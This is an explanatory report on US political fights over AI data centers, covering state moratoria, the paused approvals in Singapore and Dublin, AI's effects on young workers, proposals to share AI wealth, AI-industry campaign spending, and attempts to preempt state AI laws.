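Some of these bills could speed up construction before they slow it down. One would require a state permit for computing sites of 75 megawatts or more that start construction on or after September 1, 2027. Developers who can get the approvals they need before then would have a reason to break ground early.

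### New York and Maine

New York froze data centers before Texas did. In the summer of 2026, its governor ordered a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The governor also directed the state's environmental department to identify new rules during the pause. Because the order applies to environmental permits, it should also cover many sites that generate their own power, which Abbott's August order did not. Smaller data centers can still go ahead, and a developer might try to split a large project into pieces below the threshold.

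Maine's legislature passed a broader measure that would have barred permits until November 2027. The governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. Although she objected only to that omission, the veto left the whole state open to data centers, and the fight continued in towns, which held eight of November's local referendums. The veto also illustrates a weakness of statewide moratoria, which stop towns from accepting data centers even though opponents defend a town's right to refuse them.

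New York's order and Maine's bill both had end dates. Hinojosa's moratorium would end only when the legislature acted, so it could be shorter than either or much longer.

### How longer pauses ended

Singapore and Dublin are a better test of whether a freeze lasts, because both kept one in place for years. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity on an island with little room for solar panels or wind turbines. It lifted the pause in 2022 but made companies compete for a limited amount of capacity by showing that their designs were efficient and would benefit the economy. In 2023 the government awarded four winners about 80 megawatts in total, compared with the more than 1,000 megawatts that existing data centers already had. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 more megawatts.

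Many companies instead built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. Singapore limited the growth of demand on its own grid but moved much of the construction next door. Texas developers could likewise turn to other states, although few can offer as much land and power.

In Dublin, the grid operator effectively stopped taking new data centers around the end of 2021 because the city's network was short of capacity. Existing agreements remained in force, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024 as companies filled and expanded sites they had already secured. Some developers sought gas connections to generate their own power. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy allowing new connections for data centers that provide enough generation or storage to match their demand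 and, after a transition period, get most of their electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland.

Neither Singapore's pause nor Ireland's became a permanent ban, but the rules that replaced them still limited construction. Singapore's were stricter because they capped total capacity, whereas any number of companies can build in Ireland if they meet the terms. Officials imposed both pauses mainly because electricity was short, and they could end them once they had rules for allocating it. Hinojosa also has to satisfy voters who want to be able to reject data centers, and better grid-connection rules would not let them do that.

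None of the main Texas bills limits total data center capacity, so they resemble Ireland's approach more than Singapore's. Perry says many developers already do what SB 338 would require. If Hinojosa accepted that bill as sufficient and lifted her moratorium, the bill would probably change how companies cool their data centers more than how many they build.

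## Job loss, and whether shared AI wealth would quiet it

New rules on cooling water and grid connections don't help people who lose their jobs to AI. Job loss was a minor complaint in the zoning fights, but it could anger many people who live far from any data center, unless AI also creates enough wealth to compensate those who lose work.

### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing work for some people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable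 gap.

Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the others, which leaves a gap of about 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data available in July 2025, so it is widening. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. This makes organized protest less likely, because people who were never hired have no colleagues to strike with and rarely learn why the job wasn't there.

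*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and train when they work from home, and the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. The paper analyzes 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

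The timing also favors remote work over AI as the explanation. David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

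Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they account for remote work, and that it was still widening in mid-2026. They concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. Perhaps remote work started the decline and AI prolonged it. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

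Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in June, July and August, when the class of 2026 left college. A jump would be expected if AI were already shutting graduates out of work altogether. Average summer unemployment among recent graduates had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started, which added nearly two points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase.

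Their result is compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed, even though an exposed occupation has lost a young worker. The graduate may well be angry, but the unemployment rate won't reflect it.

### What people fear

Public fear of job loss from AI far exceeds the losses measured so far. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field (KERA News, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*). Some graduates booed commencement speakers in spring 2026, while economists pointed to other causes of the weak job market (Rogelberg, 2026, *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*). In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. By contrast, executives surveyed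 by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years.

Americans are also unusually gloomy about AI in general. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, 35% of American respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 69% of Chinese respondents, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

But fear of automation was widespread long before the data center fights. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said they worried about a future in which computers and robots could do more human jobs, and 85% favored limiting machines to dangerous work, but no such limit followed. Widespread fear can evidently coexist with rapid adoption for years, at least while most people still have jobs.

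### How robots changed votes

Industrial robots provide the best evidence on how automation affects elections, because economists can see where factories installed them. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. It estimates each region's exposure from the industries the region had before the robots arrived. To separate the effect of robots from local conditions, it also uses the pace of adoption in other countries, which those conditions could hardly have caused.

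Radical-right parties won about 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions with one standard deviation more exposure. This is a large effect relative to their average vote share of 5.7%, but most voters in exposed regions still supported other parties. Left-wing parties, which offered more redistribution, gained nothing.

The economists also compared individuals. They used age, sex, education and the region's earlier job market to predict what work each person would once have done, and measured exposure to robots from that. Current jobs are a poor guide because someone who now drives a delivery van might have worked in a car plant without robots. Bocconi University, where all three economists teach, reports that in the 2021 version of the study, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.

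*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) applied a similar method to the 2016 American presidential election. Donald Trump improved most on the previous Republican candidate's vote in places where robot use had grown most. Frey and colleagues calculated that if robot use had not grown in the years before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have changed the result.

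Neither study shows that robots led voters to demand fewer robots. Trump campaigned mainly against imports and immigration, and American factories kept installing robots after he won. Anelli and colleagues describe experiments that may help explain this. In one, people choosing which workers to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was new labor-saving machinery than when it was an ordinary reorganization. In another, people wanted protection from foreign trade even when technology had caused the job losses.

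Telling workers that automation is the real cause of job losses may not redirect their anger either. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told Americans about the present and expected effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego et al., 2022) found that workers in Spain who worried about technology showed little extra demand for compensation and preferred policies that would slow the technology down.

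Job losses from AI might be harder to blame on something else than losses from factory robots, because millions of people use chatbots themselves and a data center is a large, visible target. But robots replaced factory workers in particular regions, whereas the likely losers from AI are young office workers scattered across cities. Their votes may decide fewer close contests.

### When compensation has worked

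McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, and that anger will overwhelm any permissive policy unless the government shares the gains broadly. He proposes retraining, income support for displaced workers, and taxes on the gains from AI. The Spanish results suggest that some workers would still prefer a slower rollout, but some evidence suggests that compensation softens the political effect of job loss. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) found that President George W. Bush lost more support in 2004 where more workers had lost jobs to foreign competition, but that this effect was smaller where more of those workers qualified for federal aid.

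Governments should in principle find it easier to compensate workers for automation than for foreign competition. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the European robot studies, notes that companies that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they generate money that governments can redistribute. In practice, the gains may reach workers very late. Frey and colleagues cite estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%.

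Dockworkers on the American West Coast got their share much sooner. In 1960 their union agreed to let employers introduce new machinery in exchange for about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. For the next decade, containers transformed the ports with little resistance, but the dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days in 1971 and 1972. They could negotiate the 1960 deal because they could close the ports, whereas graduates whom no company has hired have no comparable leverage.

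Workers who lose their jobs may also lose more than income. Brookings describes research that connects automation to the fear of losing social status, and a monthly check might not restore that status.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money and now holds more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. The first dividend was $1,000. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and was back to $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend would have had to be about $3,300 to match the first one after inflation.

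Alaskans support oil. In 2014 they voted to keep a tax cut for oil companies, and in 2020 about 58% rejected higher taxes on the largest fields. But the companies far outspent their opponents, and most Alaskans had other reasons to support oil. The industry employs people, and the taxes it pays let the state abolish its income tax two years before the first dividend. Nobody can observe an Alaska with oil and no dividend, so we don't know how much the dividend itself adds to that support.

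Alaska's oil dividend probably increases support for drilling less than enthusiasts for AI dividends hope, because the payment hardly depends on new drilling. Royalties go into the fund's principal, and the dividend formula uses several years of investment earnings. A resident who blocked an oil field this year would receive almost the same check next year. An AI dividend from a broadly invested national fund would likewise hardly depend on new data centers, so people would want to protect the fund but could still oppose a data center near their homes.

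Alaskans have wanted to protect the dividend. In 1999, 83% voted against a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that legislators could set the dividend each year, as they do with other spending. Walker, far behind in the polls, abandoned his reelection campaign in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full amount under the old formula.

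Even so, Dunleavy could rarely deliver it. His deep cuts to the university and other services prompted a campaign to recall him, and the legislature kept approving smaller dividends. For the 2025 payment, the old formula would have given each person more than $3,500. By then, schools and roads depended on the same fund, so the dividend competed with them for money. If Washington used AI revenue both to replace lost income taxes and to pay a dividend, Congress could face the same fight in every budget.

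### Proposals to share the wealth from AI

Several of the most prominent proposals come from the AI companies. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies pay a national fund 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, alongside a tax on land. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

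In October 2025, Anthropic published a set of ideas that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. President Trump has suggested a dividend that would go only to communities near data centers.

AI revenue is still far too small to fund large payments to the public. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $1 billion, or $3 per American. Paying everyone in the country $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion annually. To cover that, a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $6.8 trillion, nearly seven times what Anthropic was worth at its public offering.

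A shared fund would pay people more if AI came to dominate the economy, but most current disputes over data center sites will be over by then. A government that wants consent now could give people shares in a fund before the fund earns much. People would have to believe that later governments would leave the fund alone, and Alaskans have some reason to doubt that, because their state has cut the dividends from its oil fund.

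### Why losing work could mean losing leverage

Some writers think the larger danger is that people would no longer have the power to insist on a dividend. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil in countries whose governments live on oil revenue. Those governments can neglect their people's education and health because they don't depend on taxing workers. If AI does most of the work, Drago and Laine argue, companies and states could likewise lose their reason to invest in ordinary people.

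*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond wages. Economies serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments listen to people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could fill many of these roles without anyone seizing power. Companies that relied less on people would earn more, and could then press for laws and spread ideas that favored relying on people even less.

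Political scientists disagree about how well the comparison with oil holds. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing reliance on resources made them more authoritarian. Ross's correlation may have arisen because weak democracies had fewer other industries and so relied more on oil.

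Norway is the usual counterexample to the pessimists' view. It had a parliament and independent courts long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and has put the proceeds into a fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. A rule limits government spending from the fund to about 3% of its value a year, and the money helps pay for public services rather than being mailed out as checks. Sharing the wealth has not ended opposition to drilling, though. Successive governments have kept the waters around the Lofoten islands closed to drilling because fishing communities and environmental groups oppose it.

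Norway's example rebuts only part of the argument, because the country has always needed its people's work. The oil industry employs a small share of Norwegians, and the others still work, pay income tax and can strike. Retired people are a closer comparison, since they do little paid work. Politicians in most democracies are still afraid to cut their pensions, so people can have political power through their votes even when they don't work. But current workers also have a reason to protect pensions, because they expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet tried to maintain the rights of a majority whose work isn't needed.

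As AI displaces workers, their anger could grow while their leverage shrinks. To illustrate, let *s* be the share of workers displaced. Suppose anger is proportional to *s*, leverage is proportional to the share still employed, 1 − *s*, and political pressure is anger multiplied by leverage, or *s*(1 − *s*). Pressure is then 0.09 at 10% displacement, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%, even though anger is nine times as high as it was at 10%.

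Votes and courts change the result if they keep their force. If they add a constant 0.5 to leverage, pressure equals *s*(1.5 − *s*). It then peaks at 75% displacement and is still 0.5 when nobody has work, twice the highest level in the first version. These numbers are invented, and real anger need not grow in a straight line. But the pessimists and their critics disagree largely about the leverage that votes and courts add, and whether it would survive once governments no longer needed workers' taxes.

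People can also feel powerless well before they lose any legal rights. In a study by Anelli and colleagues, Europeans more exposed to robots were less confident that they could influence politics, though they had the same vote as everyone else. If job losses discourage people in this way, they won't use all the leverage they have.

Workers who accept the pessimists' argument should bargain early, while employers and governments still need them, and ask for terms that later governments can't easily reverse. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the principal of the state's oil fund, and the legislature has never spent it. The constitution doesn't protect the dividend, and the legislature has repeatedly paid less than the formula amount.

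## Industry campaign money and the attempt to preempt state AI laws

Workers who want terms that later governments can't undo need legislators willing to write them. In the 2026 elections, two networks of political groups spent a combined $117 million or so to influence which legislators were elected and what they would do about AI. Technology companies and investors supplied most of the money on both sides.

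### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and spending on allies in both parties. Leading the Future's largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

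Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. According to Scripps News, Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm raised, on condition that the money not go toward elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

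Each network has a separate super PAC for each party, as HR NEWS (2026) explains. The spending and results below come from a post-election report in NDTV Profit:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stricter safety rules, with states free to make their own |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
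| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a lower total of $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference is probably spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Some of the $140 million may have been pledges that donors never paid.

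### The New York primary

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. That law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent just over $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Using federal records, Sledge found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

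Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%.

Leading the Future defeated its target but gained little on policy. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a data center moratorium, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the $8 million changed the outcome. The governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, argues that the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. Bores got a lot of publicity as an enemy of the AI industry, but he also had $15 million of advertising on his side, so his rise can't be credited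 to a backlash alone.

The $8 million spent to defeat one candidate was meant to make other politicians afraid to regulate AI, so what those politicians did next is a better measure of its success. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote major state AI laws, won seats in Congress that November with Public First's help, so writing such a law evidently did not end a career. But some legislators may have quietly decided not to propose one, which election results would not show.

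Leading the Future also lost some of its donors' support because of the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

### Why win rates say little about influence

A super PAC can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway, so Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48, compared with Public First's 10 out of 17, don't show that its money was more effective. Even if its money had no effect, a super PAC that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance should expect 38 + 4 = 42 wins out of 48, about what Leading the Future achieved.

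Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Fairshake did the same on a larger scale. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing safe candidates may still be useful because the winners may feel grateful, but their victories don't show that the money won the seats.

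Most of the riskier candidates the network backed lost. American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

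Neither these defeats nor the safe wins show whether the money worked. Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, and Building the Future backed Graham when her seat already looked vulnerable. Several of Public First's losing candidates were also Republicans.

Counts that combine AI with cryptocurrency are even harder to interpret. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. But crypto groups had spent $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race alone.

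A sound test would compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began, and with results for similar candidates of the same party who got no help. This could still mislead, because super PACs choose their races partly on private polling. A super PAC could test the effect most reliably by selecting 20 similar television markets, advertising in 10 of them, chosen at random, and comparing the votes. No AI group is known to have tried this.

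The donors also want to influence policy, not just win votes. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to compare how legislators who received their help voted on AI bills with how similar legislators voted without it. Nobody could make that comparison in early December 2026 because the new Congress had not yet met.

Some of the advertising was not about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that praised him as a Trump conservative and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". He won his primary, but voters who saw the ad could hardly have been endorsing lighter AI regulation. Carson told NOTUS that Leading the Future would struggle because AI is a subject "everyone has a view on", which makes it hard to win over a complacent public.

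### Musk's spending and lobbying

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. This money can't all be counted as spending on AI policy, because all three men have many other reasons to support Republicans.

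Companies can also lobby whoever wins. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million. These figures are two years old and cover every subject the companies lobbied on. Federal disclosure forms list those subjects but do not divide the money among them, so the totals can't show how much the companies spent opposing state AI laws.

Lobbying doesn't always work at the state level. In 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

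### The first attempts to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is a national rulebook that would displace state laws and spare companies from fighting such bills one by one. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its head, Matt Schruers, says state rules can conflict, since some require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do it. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this argument is weaker because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

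Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. By that December, critics could say that Congress had rejected preemption twice (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on December 11. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so he told federal agencies to pressure the states. The attorney general was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most "onerous" laws and deny states with those laws part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to look for grounds for preemption in existing federal law.

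Governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said an executive order couldn't block states from regulating AI. The task force was in place by January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list and most of the agencies' other work had stalled by May, according to National Law Review.

The White House also asked Congress to preempt some state AI rules, in a four-page framework published on March 20, 2026. The framework is not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

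### The FTC's argument, and pressure on Colorado and Utah

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws. The argument is that a state law could conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices if it makes a company alter a truthful answer from its AI model, perhaps to avoid unequal results for different groups. The altered answer could deceive customers, so the company could not obey both laws and the federal one would prevail.

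This is hard to apply to many of the systems states want to regulate. A score that ranks job applicants, for example, is a prediction, and it isn't obvious what would make it truthful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A court would have to settle the question.

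Federal pressure can change state policy before any court rules. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

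In Utah, the White House stopped an AI bill with a letter. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to introduce the bill again.

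### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to legislate began with a June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models but not, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), state laws on how people use them. Even so, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the bill, warning that companies would use the preemption provision in court to challenge other state laws.

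In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale few can afford. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on those companies for risk disclosure, independent audits or incident reporting. This would block much of what Fiefia had proposed in Utah. Schruers's argument that conflicting state laws are especially hard on small businesses can't justify this preemption, because the bill applies only to the largest developers.

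After Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan replaced the provision with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. She published a summary of the new version on November 19. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three. The July bill would have stopped the state from adding its own requirement.

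Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan had not released the full text, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law is stricter. That could be hard to judge if, for example, a state demanded faster reports but fewer audits than federal law does. At a debate on December 1, Schruers still wanted consistent rules across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), which a federal minimum would not guarantee.

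### Rules for models and rules for land

Almost all of these efforts target state rules about AI models, such as safety plans, audits and bans on discrimination. They would leave zoning and building permits to states and towns. If Congress overrode New York's RAISE Act, for instance, the state's pause on permits for large data centers would remain in force, as would the 44 local restrictions that voters approved in November 2026. States have a strong claim to control land use, which helped California defend its nuclear moratorium in 1983.

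Trump's executive order asks his advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws, but the draft must not preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The March framework also leaves zoning to the states, according to an unsigned online summary, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026*.

The exemption still allows general changes to permits, which could speed up data centers along with other construction. It also applies only to the proposed law, not to the litigation task force the order creates. The order never defines a "State AI law", so the task force could try to challenge a state's data center moratorium, but it would need a legal argument that a rule about buildings conflicts with federal law or unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. The administration has also acted on siting separately,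 for example through a 2025 order on federal permits.

The industry's campaign money has therefore gone mostly to the wrong level of government to help a developer who has lost a zoning vote. At least $79 million went to House and Senate races, but Congress does not issue zoning permits. A state legislature can override towns, as Texas's did when it overrode Denton's fracking ban. Leading the Future added a pro-data-center arm, Building the Future, which began running ads only in mid-October, according to Citation Needed, and whose main candidate was Graham.

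### What the money has bought

So far, the donors have probably bought access to more politicians than they have persuaded. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship, but he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat it also supported, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its own message, but he may have held those views before it supported him.

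Access could still help companies block a strict federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so even if they all agree, they need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto the result. But a bill to preempt state AI laws would also need 60 votes. If Congress does nothing, those state laws stay in force, which Leading the Future set out to prevent.

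The network avoided competitive races even though it had money to spend. In late October it had $34 million on hand but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, with less than a third of that going to competitive contests. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that AI had become too unpopular for the industry to spend openly where control of Congress was at stake. Leading the Future instead said that money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

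Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for what would happen if a much richer AI industry spent more. The two networks' combined spending equaled about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so companies could easily afford ten times as much. That would buy far more advertising in primaries, but if voters turn against candidates because AI companies support them, a larger budget could drive away more voters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

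## The race with China as a reason to override local refusals

Campaign money spent on Congress cannot reopen a site that a county has refused. People who want to overrule the county also have to explain why its decision should concern people elsewhere, and their most serious argument is the race with China. They argue that the country with the most compute will have the most capable AI, which will give it a decisive military advantage. In their view, the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China, so a county that turns one away makes every American less safe.

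President Trump wrote on August 31, 2026, that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" (The Pulse of NH, *'Let Data Reign'*). Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, warned in November that if the United States lost its lead, "all of our systems could become vulnerable" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China when it barred counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way" (The Regulatory Review, *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, 2026).

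Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a more careful case in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. They argue that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They also think a catastrophic accident would be more likely if authoritarian governments led the race, because such governments tend to hide failures.

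### Where the argument can fail

Compute matters, but the United States began with a large lead. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even if China had owned all the rest, the American lead would have been about 3 to 1, and losing a tenth of the American share would have cut it only to 2.7 to 1. China could narrow the gap by building faster, but it is short of advanced chips, and American zoning decisions don't change that. Many American data centers also have little to do with the race, since they are still used mainly for cloud computing, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

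The link between AI and security is harder to check. Extra compute protects a country only if it produces advantages that rivals can't soon copy. Rivals can study published research or steal a finished model, so a lead in data centers may protect a country less than it appears to.

The race with China is a weak reason to override a township or county that refuses data centers, but a better reason to override a whole state, because a state can block much more capacity. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers held about 45% of planned American capacity, with about 25% in Texas alone, according to Freedom Bunker (2026).

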